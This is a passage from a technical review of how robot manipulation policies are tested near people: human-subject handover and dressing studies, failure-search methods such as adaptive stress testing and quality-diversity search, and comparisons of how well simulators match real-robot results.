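The objects also started close to where they had been during training. Song and colleagues did this so that errors in finding objects would not obscure how the policy responds to people. As a result, the tests never combine an unfamiliar person with an unfamiliar layout, as almost any new home would.

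### Handing objects to strangers

Studies with recruited participants have fewer trials but more varied behaviour. In *Learning to Assist*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained π0.5 on 100 demonstrations of assembling a radio with a person. The robot exchanges tools with the person, hands over eight parts and places others itself, and must judge from the images when the person is ready. Sixteen participants, most with little experience of robots, first practised with the robot while an experimenter controlled it. Each then built the radio twice, once with each of two versions of the system.

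One version executed 4 actions between images, and the other executed 12. Executing more actions at once makes the arm move more smoothly, but it can cause premature handovers. Just before a person holds out a hand, the images in the training data still show them working, while the recorded chunk of actions already contains the start of the handover. The policy can therefore learn to start the handover before the person is ready. In two five-minute tests with an idle person, π0.5 executing 12 actions at a time offered the object too early seven times on average. Xu and colleagues prevented this by having the policy generate several possible chunks and favour those that kept the arm near its usual waiting position. The participants used the 12-action version with this correction.

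All 16 participants finished the radio with both versions, but someone had to reset the robot roughly once per assembly. The 12-action version was faster and needed fewer resets, but it bumped participants' hands eight times, compared with once for the other version. Most of the bumps were light. They tended to happen when participants held their hands higher than the people in the training data did, or near the edge of the camera's view.

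Earlier tests did not reveal this problem. In 40 assemblies of a small chair with one collaborator, who was also absent from the training data, the robot never bumped a hand. The task and settings differed, so the number of participants may not be the only reason for the different result. But people differ in where they habitually put their hands, and testing with one collaborator can't show that variation.

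Participants' opinions did not reveal the problem either. Eleven of the 16 preferred the version that bumped them more often, because it was smoother and faster. In the interviews, nobody mentioned the bumps as a source of discomfort.

### People who help the robot succeed

People made up for the robot's faults in PARTNR, but some handover studies limit how much participants can do this. In *Active Contact Sensing for Robust Robot-to-Human Object Handover* (2026), a robot handed 30 kinds of object to 12 blindfolded participants. They could not see when the gripper was about to let go, so they had less chance to compensate for a badly timed release.

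A robot that always lets go would do well in a test of only ordinary handovers. *Temporal Tactile Encoding and Compliance for Intent-Aware Robot-to-Human Bimanual Handover* (2026) therefore splits each participant's ten trials per policy equally between cases where the robot should release a package and cases where it should hold on. Some trials include a weak pull. In others, the robot bends towards the person, to check that it doesn't mistake its own movement for a pull. *Reactive Task-Oriented Robot-Human Handovers via Generative Hypothesis Selection* (2026) tests whether the object arrives the right way round. Its 12 participants had to use each object immediately, for instance by drinking from a mug or driving a screw.

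Participants also become familiar with a robot quickly. In *Learning to Plan in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026), 12 healthy adults worked with a robot to find hidden objects and succeeded in 96% of 75 trials. The share of appropriate robot responses rose from 86.6% in each person's first three trials to 95.1% in later ones. The rise most likely came from people learning what the robot could understand, since most errors came from perception or from the participants' own actions. An average over many trials per person can therefore overstate how well a robot copes with newcomers.

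### Dressing people who move

Dressing someone requires prolonged contact, so the robot can't keep its distance. In *Force-Modulated Visual Policy for Robot-Assisted Dressing with Arm Motions*, Hao, Wang and colleagues (2025) first trained a policy on simulated people with still arms. They then refined it with camera images and force readings from 192 real attempts to dress eight people who moved. The main test used two new garments and 12 participants, who made seven kinds of arm movement, some of which were not in the training data.

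In 168 trials, the robot pulled the sleeve over an average of 85% of the arm's length. The average was similar, at 86%, when participants improvised their movements, but fell to 60% when they lowered the arm. In that position, the sleeve hid most of the arm from the camera, and some participants pulled down hard on the garment, which had rarely happened in training.

In *Dressing in Motion*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded demonstrations only on people who kept their arms still, then tested the robot on nine participants who moved. A separate program tracked the arm and shifted the policy's planned movements to follow it. The robot covered 88% of the arm on average. The study had 252 trials, but only 36 per method, or about six for each kind of movement.

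The robot covered the whole arm when participants made four simple movements, such as waving, but only 77% of it when they used a phone and 50% when they reached out to receive an object. Without the tracking program, the policy covered 60% when participants reached out, so tracking didn't help there, though there were too few trials to show that it did harm.

Sun and colleagues also looked for where the method breaks down. They ran 150 trials with arm swings of 20 to 100 cm, repeated 0.2 to 1.0 times per second. Performance began to decline at 80 to 100 cm and 0.8 to 1.0 swings per second. Such a limit is more useful to a care home than an average, because staff can compare it with how their residents move. However, participants kept the arm still until it was in the sleeve, so the limit doesn't apply to the start of the task.

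### What researchers cannot test on people

Researchers can't let a robot strike a volunteer hard, or put a frail person beside a policy they expect to cause collisions. Even milder tests need precautions. Song and colleagues kept an emergency stop within reach and gave participants a break after every 45 minutes. Because the participants were employees, an internal review also considered whether they might feel pressured to take part.

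Precautions limit what a study can measure. Hao and colleagues ended a trial when the force exceeded 18 N or the participant asked to stop, so they couldn't measure how hard the robot would otherwise have pulled. Sun and colleagues allowed up to 120 N at the robot's tool, so a policy that fails under one study's limit might continue under the other's. Participants' arms also grew tired, so Hao and colleagues kept each session to 22 trials and tested the two rival methods on only some of the movements.

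Tests often leave out the people who would benefit most. The participants in that study were 21 to 39 years old, and their large arm movements stood in for tremors and spasms. A study in *Kiri-Spoon* (2025) comparing automatic and user-controlled feeding also recruited people without disabilities. These studies can reveal faults before a patient encounters them, but they can't show how the robot would behave with someone who can't pull away.

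Simulation partly makes up for the shortage of trials with real people. Hao and colleagues ran 1,680 simulated trials per method with four body sizes. Their policy covered 71% of the upper arm with cloth for the body size used to refine it and 61–63% for the other three. But the simulated limbs were cylinders, and the simulator modelled the cloth only roughly.

*Crash test-based assessment of injury risks for adults and children* describes tests in which a service robot hit crash-test dummies at 3.1 m/s, about jogging speed. For a child, the estimated risk of serious injury was 14% for the head, 20% for the neck and 50% for the chest. For an adult, the main risk was a broken shin, at 33%. A speed limit based only on adults could expose children to much more serious injuries.

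Instrumented surfaces are used to measure lighter contacts. ISO/PAS 5672 (ISO, 2023) specifies how to measure the force and pressure when a robot makes contact with a device that stands in for a person. DGUV, the German association of accident insurers, has developed such a device, and engineers can use its readings to adjust the robot's settings until the load on the body is below the limit. *Soft Responsive Materials Enhance Humanoid Safety* (2026) tested padding for a humanoid robot by dropping a 5 kg weight onto each sample from a height of 1 m and recording the force with a sensor underneath.

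These devices all measure how harmful a given contact would be, not how often a policy would cause it. The ISO specification covers professional use and excludes consumer and medical robots, although engineers may apply its methods to them. It also does not cover friction, falls or the choice of which contacts to test. A learned policy may move differently around each new person, so testers must first find the situations in which it hits people.

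## How can testers find failures that a fixed list of tests misses?

Fixed test lists such as LIBERO-Plus contain only the changes their designers thought of. A search program uses the results of earlier runs to choose the next situation to test, so it can reach failures that nobody predicted. One such search found that an established program for helping people steer a robot arm could stop the arm at the wrong bottle even when the person steered almost perfectly. But searches can also produce people and scenes that would never occur, so testers need ways to keep them plausible.

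### Average performance and the search for failures

A robot's overall failure rate depends on how often each situation *x* arises and how often the robot fails in it:

p(failure) = Σ p(x) · p(failure | x)

To estimate how often a robot will fail, a tester samples situations about as often as they would arise in use. A search looks for situations in which the robot is likely to fail. Many searches ignore how often those situations arise, so a failure they find doesn't show how often the robot will fail that way.

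Suppose a search finds that a robot hits a person's arm half the time when the person reaches under the gripper as it closes. If people do this once in 20 tasks, it adds 2.5 percentage points to the collision rate. If they do it once in 1,000 tasks, it adds 0.05 points. The search result would be the same in both cases, so it doesn't show how often the collision would happen in use. Random testing can estimate that frequency, but 500 random episodes would have a 61% chance of missing the rarer situation altogether.

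When a search selects the test scenes, the failure rate mostly measures how good the search is at finding failures. *FATE-VLA* (Kanwal, Valle and colleagues, 2026) tested GR00T N1.6 on a simple task of picking up objects. The same policy succeeded in 64.4% of scenes chosen by a simpler method and 34.7% of those chosen by the paper's search. *VLAMotor* (2026) reports that 1,108 of 1,200 generated tests made VLAs fail. Neither result estimates how often these policies would fail in a home.

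### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely sequence of disturbances that ends in a failure, so it takes p(x) into account. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) describes a loop that repeats at every time step:

1. A search program chooses a disturbance, such as a person's hand speeding up.
2. The simulator applies the disturbance, and the system under test responds.
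3. The simulator reports how likely the disturbance was and whether a failure occurred.
4. The search program receives a reward based on both and learns by trial and error which sequences earn the most.

*Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing* (2021) states the goal as an optimisation problem. If a_t is the disturbance at step t, s_t the state of the scene and E the set of states that count as failures, the search should

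maximise p(a₁ | s₁) · p(a₂ | s₂) · … · p(a_T | s_T), provided that the run ends in E.

For example, suppose a robot hits a person if the person's hand lurches 30 cm sideways, which has a probability of 1 in 10,000. The robot also hits the person if the hand drifts slightly to the left three times in a row. Each drift has a probability of 1 in 10, so all three have a probability of 1 in 1,000. The search should return the three drifts because they are more likely than the lurch.

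The search program starts with no failures to learn from, so the standard reward in *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020) subtracts the distance by which a run missed a failure. Runs that come closer to failing therefore score higher. The reward in *Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts* (2023) also includes a fixed penalty for any run without a failure. Without this penalty, a likely run that nearly failed could score higher than an unlikely run that did fail.

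The method comes from aviation. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) applied it to a prototype of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of possible collisions, and found several kinds of near mid-air collision. The results contributed to the system's certification case.

The main difficulty for robots near people is estimating how likely each human movement is. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) applied the method to self-driving cars and listed more realistic pedestrian models as future work. If a model underestimates how often people lunge for a falling cup, the search will tend to return other failures. The probability of the sequence it returns is also not the robot's failure rate, since many other sequences may lead to failure. *ROBOGATE* points out that the method suits events that unfold over time better than fixed settings such as a camera's position.

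### Filling a grid with worst cases

A search that looks only for the worst outcome tends to return many versions of the same failure. Quality-diversity search looks for bad outcomes across a range of different scenarios. Fontaine and Nikolaidis (2020), in *A Quality Diversity Approach to Automatically Generating Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*, applied it to robots that work with people, using an algorithm called MAP-Elites. The tester first chooses two or more properties that should vary and divides their ranges into a grid of cells. The algorithm then works as follows:

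1. Generate some random scenarios and simulate them.
2. Put each scenario in the cell that matches its properties. If several fall in one cell, keep only the one in which the robot did worst.
3. Pick a stored scenario at random, change it slightly and simulate the new version.
4. Store the new scenario if its cell is empty or if the robot did worse than in the scenario already there.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the computing budget runs out.

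In this invented example, a person and a robot reach for different cups. Each cell gives the longest time the robot has taken so far, with a limit of 10 seconds.

| Speed of the person's hand | Cups 5–10 cm apart | Cups 10–20 cm apart | Cups 20–30 cm apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 m/s | 6 s | 5 s | 4 s |
| 0.5–1.0 m/s | 9 s | 6 s | empty |
| 1.0–1.5 m/s | 10 s (failed) | 8 s | 5 s |

Suppose the algorithm picks the 8-second scenario, in which the hand moves at 1.1 m/s and the cups are 18 cm apart. It changes these values to 0.9 m/s and 21 cm, and the robot takes 7 seconds. The new scenario fills the empty cell. If the cups had been 17 cm apart and the robot had taken 5 seconds, the algorithm would have discarded the scenario, because that cell already holds a 6-second one. Since each cell keeps only its worst scenario, a grid full of failures does not mean the robot usually fails.

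Fontaine and Nikolaidis tested a program that helps a person steer a robot arm with a joystick by predicting which of two bottles the person wants and moving the arm towards it. Their grid varied the distance between the bottles and how far the simulated person strayed from the best path. After 10,000 simulations, MAP-Elites had filled 63% of the cells, compared with 48% for random sampling and 39% for CMA-ES, which searched only for scenarios that slowed the robot. Random sampling filled fewer cells than MAP-Elites because most randomly placed bottles are a similar distance apart.

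The algorithm found the expected failures, in which the person steered badly, and also the wrong-bottle failure mentioned above. When one bottle stood behind the other, the robot approached the nearer one on its way to the farther one and stopped there. Fontaine and Nikolaidis traced this to a rule that made the program overconfident about any object close to the gripper. Without the rule, the arm reached the right bottle. The simulated person's behavior was also part of the cause, since a real user could have freed the arm by pushing the joystick harder.

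The search found the problem even though neither axis of the grid measured whether the bottles were in line. A tester who wants to know how closely the bottles must line up would have to add alignment to the grid and search again.

### Quality-diversity search for VLAs

*Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applied this kind of search to three VLAs on LIBERO's Spatial tasks. Its method, Q-DEG, varies 25 numbers that set the positions of the objects, camera and light and the colours of the table and reflections. Q-DEG sorts scenes into a grid by the policy's internal response to the first image instead of by properties a tester chose, so two scenes that look alike to a person fall in different cells if the policy's network responds to them differently.

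The table gives the success rates of the original policies, in percent, on scenes that Q-DEG and two simpler methods had found.

| Scenes | π0-FAST | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tasks | 97 | 96 | 98 |
| Found by small random changes | 29 | 56 | 77 |
| Found by a search for failures alone | 28 | 46 | 55 |
| Found by Q-DEG | 55 | 47 | 38 |

These results can't be used to rank the policies, because each search targeted one policy and the scenes therefore differed between policies. For all three policies, Q-DEG found more varied scenes than the other two methods. Q-DEG also found the most scenes for π0.5, the hardest of the three policies to make fail.

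Zhao and colleagues ran each scene four times and counted it only if the policy both failed and succeeded at least once. This removes impossible scenes, but it also removes some of the most serious failures. If the policy succeeds in a scene 20% of the time, there is a 41% chance that it will fail all four runs and the scene will be discarded. A scene in which it succeeds 95% of the time has a 19% chance of being counted. When Zhao and colleagues sampled scenes from the whole permitted range, π0-FAST failed so consistently that no scene qualified. Testers could keep such scenes if a planning program showed that the task was possible, as Guru and colleagues did in their household tests.

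Fixing the failures that one search finds may leave others in place. Zhao and colleagues retrained each policy on its own successful attempts in the scenes Q-DEG had found. π0.5's success rate then rose from 38% to 82% on further Q-DEG scenes, but only from 55% to 58% on scenes from a search that looked only for failures. OpenVLA-OFT's success rate on that second set rose from 46% to 76%. A tester therefore needs to search again after each fix, preferably with a different method.

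### Learning to predict the outcome

Simulating a task shared by a person and a robot can take a couple of minutes, so 10,000 runs one after another would take about two weeks. *Surrogate Assisted Generation of Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (Bhatt, Nemlekar and colleagues, 2023) reduces the number of simulations with a surrogate model, a neural network that predicts how a scenario will turn out. The search first explores many scenarios using only these predictions. The full simulator then runs a varied selection of the scenarios predicted to go badly. The simulated outcomes go into the grid and become training data for the network, and the process repeats.

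The network's early predictions are poor, so the search tends to pick scenarios that the network wrongly predicts will go very badly. Simulating those scenarios produces the data needed to correct its predictions.

In one task, a person labels packages while a robot stamps them, and the robot tries to avoid the package the person is heading for. The search found a case where the robot headed for the nearest package because the person seemed more likely to want one of the other two. But the person wanted the same package, so the robot had to go all the way back to another one.

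After 10,000 full simulations, the surrogate methods had produced better grids than every alternative in two of three comparisons. In the third, they had no clear advantage over MAP-Elites. They saved time only when simulations were slow. In the joystick task, where a run lasts a few seconds, the extra computing took longer than the simulations it replaced.

Kanwal and colleagues used a similar idea to test four VLAs. One version of their method gives each candidate scene a score:

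score = α · (predicted probability of failure) + (1 − α) · (difference from scenes already tested)

The weight α rises to a maximum of 0.85 as testing continues, so early tests explore widely and later ones concentrate on likely failures. The scenes included no people and varied only in which object the robot had to pick up and how that object was placed.

### Predicting failures from edited images

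Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Red Teaming*, estimated how much a change would harm a policy without running the robot under that change. Their method needs only the policy, images from ordinary episodes and the policy's ordinary success rate:

1. Take the first camera image from each of about 100 ordinary episodes.
2. Ask an image-editing model to make a change, such as adding a person close to the table. A vision-language model picks the best of four attempts or rejects them all.
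3. Feed the edited images to the policy and measure how far its internal response is from its responses to training images.
4. Flag the images for which this distance exceeds a threshold. The predicted success rate is the share of images not flagged.

The threshold is set so that the predicted success rate matches the policy's actual success rate under ordinary conditions. If a policy normally succeeds 65% of the time, the threshold flags 35% of unedited images. If it then flags 90% of images with blue lighting, the predicted success rate under blue light is 10%.

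Majumdar and colleagues checked the predictions for two policies in more than 500 trials on a real arm, covering 12 changes. The predicted and measured success rates differed by 10 percentage points on average for one policy and 19 for the other. With only about 20 trials per change, much of that difference could be due to chance. The method also ranked the changes fairly well, with rank correlations of 0.8 and 0.7, where 1 is a perfect match.

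For the first policy, the method correctly predicted that a person standing close to the table would matter much less than a different table height. Raising or lowering the table by a few centimetres reduced success from about 65% to about 10%, while the person made little difference. But the person was only a visual distraction. The method uses the first image of each episode, so it can't predict what happens when someone reaches in later, and it predicts task success, not collisions. Majumdar and colleagues note that it also misses changes the camera can't see, such as a heavier object.

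Someone also has to choose which changes to try, so the method does not discover unfamiliar kinds of failure by itself. It lets testers check a long list of changes with little effort, and they can use the worst predicted results to choose which trials to run on the real robot.

### Choosing the most informative real trials

Active testing also chooses each trial based on earlier ones, but its aim is to map a policy's performance accurately, including where the policy does well. Liao, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies*, tested how many trials this saves. They trained π0 on three tasks with a real arm and varied the object's position on an 11 × 11 grid, the table height and the camera's position. They then ran every combination the arm could reach, which took 2,331 trials of about a minute each.

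Active testing starts with 30 random trials. A statistical model uses the results to predict the score for every untested combination and to estimate how uncertain each prediction is. Testers then run the trial expected to reduce the uncertainty most, updating the model after each result. With a limit of 100 trials, active testing typically matched random testing's best accuracy in 20 to 40 fewer trials.

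Liao and colleagues made the comparison by replaying their recorded results, so no operator followed the method live. They ran each combination once and assumed that the policy would behave the same way each time. At the one-minute average, the method would save 20 to 40 minutes per task, though the saving would matter more for tests that need a volunteer. In *Efficient Evaluation of Multi-Task Robot Policies With Active Experiment Selection*, Anwar, Gupta and colleagues also consider the effort each trial takes when choosing the next one.

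A model that is accurate on average may still miss a small region of severe failures. Once the model assigns high confidence to a region being safe, active testing is unlikely to select more tests there. Active testing is therefore better for measuring known factors than for finding rare collisions.

### Are the discovered people and scenes plausible?

The main objection to searching for failures is that almost any robot will fail if the simulated person behaves strangely enough. Such failures are easy to find but of little use to a developer. Fontaine and Nikolaidis give the example of a user who always pushes the joystick the wrong way.

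Testers can limit the search to likely behaviour. Adaptive stress testing does this with probabilities, but factories rarely have data on how often workers make each mistake. *Testing Robot System Safety by creating Hazardous Human Worker Behavior in Simulation* (Huck, Ledermann and Kröger, 2021) uses simpler limits. In its example, a worker walks between two stations, picks up parts, waits and puts parts down. These four actions can form 4,096 different sequences of six. The program first rejects impossible sequences, such as those in which the worker puts down a part they never picked up. It then prioritises sequences that differ from the normal routine by the fewest errors. An error is adding an action, leaving one out, replacing one or swapping two neighbouring actions. For example, waiting before putting a part down, instead of after, counts as one error.

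Within those sequences, the program searches for the most dangerous timing and movements. It scores the risk at each moment as zero if the robot is moving slowly, higher as a faster robot gets closer to the worker, and highest if they collide hard. The number of errors is only a rough guide to how likely a sequence is, since some single errors are common and others almost never happen.

In *Virtual Adversarial Humans finding Hazards in Robot Workplaces* (2021), a simulated person learned to provoke unsafe situations in six industrial workplaces. This is a reasonable way to test a safety system that should protect people whatever they do, but it is less useful for judging how well a policy works with cooperative people.

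Another reply is to compare the simulated person's movements with human motion data. He, Erickson and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Assistive Robustness Via the Natural-Adversarial Frontier*, trained simulated people to make an assistive robot fail while still moving naturally. Each simulated person maximises

−R − λ · D

where R is the robot's reward for doing its task and D measures how far the person's movements are from a set of reference movements. A second network, trained to tell the two sets of movements apart, provides D. With λ at zero, the person does anything that makes the robot fail. As λ increases, the person has to move more naturally.

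Repeating the training with many values of λ produces a curve of how badly the robot can fail at each level of naturalness, so testers don't have to decide in advance how unnatural a person's movements may be. A robot that fails only with very unnatural movements is more robust than one that also fails with natural ones. In a task where the robot scratches a person's itch, He and colleagues found natural-looking movements that caused failures even in policies trained to be robust. They also report that the method found failures more effectively than an expert who tried to make the robot do badly.

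However, their reference movements came from a simulated person, so "natural" meant similar to that simulation. Recordings of real people would help. In *Learning Robot Policies for Whole-Body Mobility Assistance via Dynamic Human Motion Generation* (2026), simulated people trained to match motion-capture data moved realistically, while those trained without it adopted unnatural postures. But if all the recordings come from healthy adults, a tremor or a stumble will count as unnatural, and the search will avoid such movements even though the people who make them may need the robot most.

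The search can also produce implausible scenes. Bhatt and colleagues repair invalid scenes by moving the objects as little as possible until they fit in the workspace without colliding. Each repair lowers the scene's score, which steers the search away from such scenes. Zhao and colleagues also use repair to keep the scene consistent with the robot's instruction. If the instruction is to pick up the bowl next to the plate and the search has moved the two apart, a program moves them close together again.

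Every case in LIBERO-MAX passed automatic checks, such as whether objects were stable and visible, but Zhang and colleagues say these checks do not establish that people would find the scenes natural.

Some failures found in simulation are caused by faults in the simulator, and a search that is rewarded for failures will tend to find these faults. Bhatt and colleagues' search exploited an error in the simulated arm, which could not reach some places that the real arm could. In *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (2026), five engineers reviewed 40 moments when software had flagged a suspected physics error in one task. In 38 of them, the robot had been acting sensibly until then.

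Testers can rule out simulator faults by recreating a failure on a real robot. Fontaine and Nikolaidis did this for some of their scenarios, and Bhatt and colleagues for four of theirs, with a person copying the simulated person's movements. This is good evidence that the failures can happen, but it doesn't show how often people would move that way unprompted. Bhatt and colleagues did not test this because the failures are so rare that a study would need a very large number of participants.

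## When can a simulator's verdict be trusted?

Simulators can often identify the better of two policies, but they are less reliable at predicting how often either will succeed on a real robot. Their accuracy also depends on what the tester changes. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (June 2026) compared three simulators with a real arm. One of them, VLA-Arena, put five policies in the right order when the testers reworded the instructions, but its order was unrelated to the real one when they altered the images. There is much less evidence about simulated people.

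### Where the gap comes from

The sim-to-real gap is the set of differences between a simulator and the physical world that change how a policy behaves. The most obvious difference is visual. For a policy trained on real camera images, the simulator is itself a distribution shift. Sedlacek, Yefanov and colleagues (2025) point out in *REALM* that crude images artificially lower such a policy's scores, so a tester may blame a new tablecloth for a failure that the rendering caused. To check their own simulator's images, they replayed one arm movement in reality and in simulation and compared which parts of the picture the policy π0 attended to. The similarity was 0.85, where 1 means identical.

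The same command can also move the two arms differently. Sedlacek and colleagues recorded three movements of a real arm, replayed them in the simulator and adjusted 14 numbers, a friction setting and an inertia setting for each of the seven joints, to make this sum as small as possible:

L = Σ ‖q_real − q_sim‖²

Here q is the list of joint angles at one moment, and the sum runs over every moment of the three recordings.

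Contact is harder to match because it depends on weight, friction and stiffness, which a camera can't measure directly. *RobotArena ∞* (Jangir, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) builds simulated scenes automatically from videos of robots at work. Its software estimates the camera's position, each object's shape and pose, the background and the arm's controller settings. The objects' physical properties are estimated by Gemini, a general-purpose AI model. If Gemini underestimates a mug's friction, the simulated robot may drop a mug that the real one would hold.

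Some simulators leave much of the scene out of the physics. *DREAM* (Sato, Matsushima and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs a workspace from a short video but simulates only the ground, the robot and the movable objects. Everything else is just a background image, so the arm could pass through a shelf without registering a collision.

Delay and sensor noise also contribute. Many simulators pause the simulated world while the policy computes, and some supply exact positions that a real robot would have to estimate. The validation studies described below measure overall agreement and don't isolate either effect, but the earlier results for DynamicVLA and blurred images suggest that both matter.

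Finally, simulated people may not behave like real ones. No amount of better rendering or physics corrects that.

### Three measures of agreement

To validate a simulator, testers run the same policies in the simulator and on a real robot, then compare the two lists of success rates. Pearson correlation measures how closely the pairs of rates fit a straight line:

r = Σ (x_i − x̄)(y_i − ȳ) / √[ Σ (x_i − x̄)² · Σ (y_i − ȳ)² ]

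Here x_i is the real success rate of policy i, y_i is its success rate in simulation, and x̄ and ȳ are the averages. A value of 1 means the points lie exactly on a rising line, and 0 means there is no linear relation.

Rank correlation, also called Spearman's ρ, considers only the order of the policies. If there are no ties,

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d_i² / [n(n² − 1)]

where d_i is the difference between a policy's real and simulated ranks and n is the number of policies.

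Mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) also accounts for how much a ranking mistake matters. For each policy, the tester finds the others that the simulator wrongly ranks above or below it, and takes the largest difference in real success rate between that policy and any of them. The MMRV is the average of these differences over all policies, so 0 means no ranking mistakes.

The invented example below has three policies and three simulators.

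| | Real robot | Simulator 1 | Simulator 2 | Simulator 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 80% | 50% | 80% | 60% |
| Policy B | 60% | 30% | 50% | 80% |
| Policy C | 50% | 20% | 60% | 50% |
| Pearson correlation | | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.14 |
| Rank correlation | | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| MMRV | | 0 | 0.067 | 0.133 |

Simulator 2 swaps B and C, whose real rates differ by 10 points. The largest violation is 0 for A and 0.10 for both B and C, so the average, or MMRV, is 0.067. Simulator 3 swaps A and B, whose real rates differ by 20 points, so its MMRV is twice as high, although its rank correlation is the same. Simulator 1 scores perfectly on all three measures even though all its rates are 30 points too low.

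Pearson correlation is easy to inflate. Adding a fourth policy that always fails, both in simulation and in reality, raises Simulator 3's correlation from 0.14 to 0.88, even though the simulator still ranks the wrong policy first. A high correlation across policies of very different quality is therefore weak evidence that a simulator can correctly rank policies of similar quality.

### Three simulators and one real arm

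The June 2026 comparison tested five VLAs on nine tabletop tasks: π0, π0-FAST, π0.5, GR00T N1.6 and GR00T N1.7. The researchers matched the tasks as closely as they could across VLA-Arena, SIMPLER, REALM and a real arm, and ran 11,800 simulated and 1,115 real episodes. They changed the images (blur, contrast and lighting), the layout, the wording of the instruction or the object handled. SIMPLER covered only seven of the nine tasks and has no test with unfamiliar objects. The table gives rank correlations with the real results, followed by averages of the other two measures.

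| Change | VLA-Arena | SIMPLER | REALM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 0.00 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Layout | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| Instruction wording | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Unfamiliar object | 0.50 | not tested | 0.70 |
| Average rank correlation | 0.575 | 0.400 | 0.700 |
| Average Pearson correlation | 0.725 | 0.402 | 0.785 |
| Average MMRV | 0.060 | 0.128 | 0.030 |

REALM did best on all three averages, but no simulator was best for every kind of change. SIMPLER, the weakest overall, had the highest rank correlation for altered images. VLA-Arena's rank correlation for altered images was zero, and its mistakes were large. It placed GR00T N1.7 fourth and π0-FAST second, but on the real arm GR00T N1.7 came first and π0-FAST came last.

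VLA-Arena and REALM were equally useful for a developer who only wants to know which policy is best. Both ranked π0.5 first under every kind of change, which was correct in three of four cases.

These figures are uncertain. With only five policies, a simulator that ranked them at random would reach a rank correlation of 0.7 or more about 12% of the time. The real ranking is uncertain too. The researchers ran five real trials for each combination of policy, task and change, so each real success rate is based on about 45 episodes. If two policies both succeed about half the time, their measured rates will typically differ by around 10 points by chance. Repeating the real trials could reorder the policies and change every correlation in the table.

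REALM may also have had an advantage because Sedlacek and colleagues had designed it around DROID, the set-up used for the real arm. DROID is a standard combination of arm and cameras that many laboratories use. The researchers comparing the simulators also altered REALM's layout test. The original mostly changed surrounding objects and left the target in place, so they moved the target as well. REALM's 0.90 for layout comes from this modified version. The researchers caution against reading their results as a definitive ranking of simulators.

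They tested one alternative explanation, that mismatched objects rather than the simulators caused the disagreements. In REALM, they replaced the banana in one task with a carrot, a cucumber and three other objects. Success rates changed, but the policies ranked in the same order. This is useful evidence against that explanation, though it comes from one task in one simulator.

### Do the same changes do the most harm?

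A tester may care less about which policy wins than about what makes a policy fail. The comparison therefore also measured whether each simulator made the right changes harmful. For each policy, the researchers rescaled the success rate S_d under change d:

I_d = (S_max − S_d) / (S_max − S_min)

S_max and S_min are the policy's highest and lowest success rates across the kinds of change. If a policy succeeds in 80% of episodes with altered images, 70% with new wording, 60% with a new layout and 40% with an unfamiliar object, its four values are 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 1. The next table gives the averages over the five policies.

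| | Images | Instruction wording | Layout | Unfamiliar object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real arm | 0.008 | 0.241 | 0.679 | 1.000 |
| REALM | 0.000 | 0.473 | 0.644 | 1.000 |
| VLA-Arena | 0.095 | 0.031 | 1.000 | 0.297 |
| SIMPLER | 0.540 | 0.340 | 0.670 | not tested |

An average rank of exactly 1.000 means that a change was the most harmful one for every policy. All five policies did worst with unfamiliar objects on the real arm and also in REALM. In VLA-Arena, all five did worst with a new layout. A developer who relied on VLA-Arena would probably have collected more demonstrations with rearranged objects instead of unfamiliar ones.

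Because the five policies agree so closely, the order of harm is firmer evidence than the rankings. But it also depends on how strong the testers made each change. They used similar blur, layouts and wording in every simulator, but each simulator had its own set of unfamiliar objects, and VLA-Arena's may have been easier to handle. The rescaling also hides the size of the effect. A policy that falls from 80% to 76% gets the same value of 1 as a policy that falls from 80% to 40%.

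### A little practice in the simulator

Policies trained on real data can fail in a simulator because the simulator is unfamiliar to them, and these failures obscure the weaknesses a tester wants to find. The researchers therefore briefly trained each policy on a few demonstrations recorded in REALM and repeated the simulated tests.

| Agreement with the real arm | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average rank correlation | 0.700 | 0.875 |
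| Average Pearson correlation | 0.785 | 0.878 |
| Average MMRV | 0.030 | 0.015 |
| Average error in the harm values I_d | 0.110 | 0.041 |

Swapping two neighbours in a ranking of five lowers the rank correlation by 0.1, so the gain in correlation amounts to correcting one or two such swaps per kind of change. The reduced error in the harm values is more striking.

Practice on five simulated demonstrations per task improved several measures, and ten gave the best agreement. With 20, the simulator was worse at showing which changes hurt a policy's real performance than it was with no practice. The researchers attribute this to overfitting. After enough practice on one simulated task, a policy may succeed there while ignoring the instruction, so rewording the instruction no longer affects it.

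This training is meant to make the test more accurate, and it doesn't necessarily improve the policy. The π policies, for example, became worse at stacking a cube. The method is also limited in practice because finding out that ten demonstrations are better than 20 requires real results. Whether ten would also be right for another simulator or set of tasks is unknown.

### What the developers' own checks cover

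Sedlacek and colleagues validated REALM themselves with nearly 800 pairs of real and simulated episodes. They tested three policies on seven tasks, with five changes to appearance or to the movement required. They measured how far the robot got through each task, for example whether it reached, grasped and lifted the object, instead of counting successes. The simulated scores correlated strongly with the real ones and were also close to them in value.

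Their check did not test reworded instructions, a notable omission because wording was one of REALM's two weakest areas in the later comparison. The 800 pairs also come to fewer than eight per combination of policy, task and change.

Yang and colleagues compared RoboLab's overall scores with ratings from RoboArena, a network of laboratories in which people run two policies on a real robot without knowing which is which and judge which performs better. RoboArena turns these judgements into a rating for each policy. The four policies scored by both systems ranked in the same order, which would happen by chance one time in 24. The Pearson correlation was only 0.68, partly because a rating and a success rate are different kinds of number.

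This check supports RoboLab's overall ranking but doesn't validate the simulator's findings about individual changes, such as the finding that policies depend more on the wrist camera's position than on the outside camera's.

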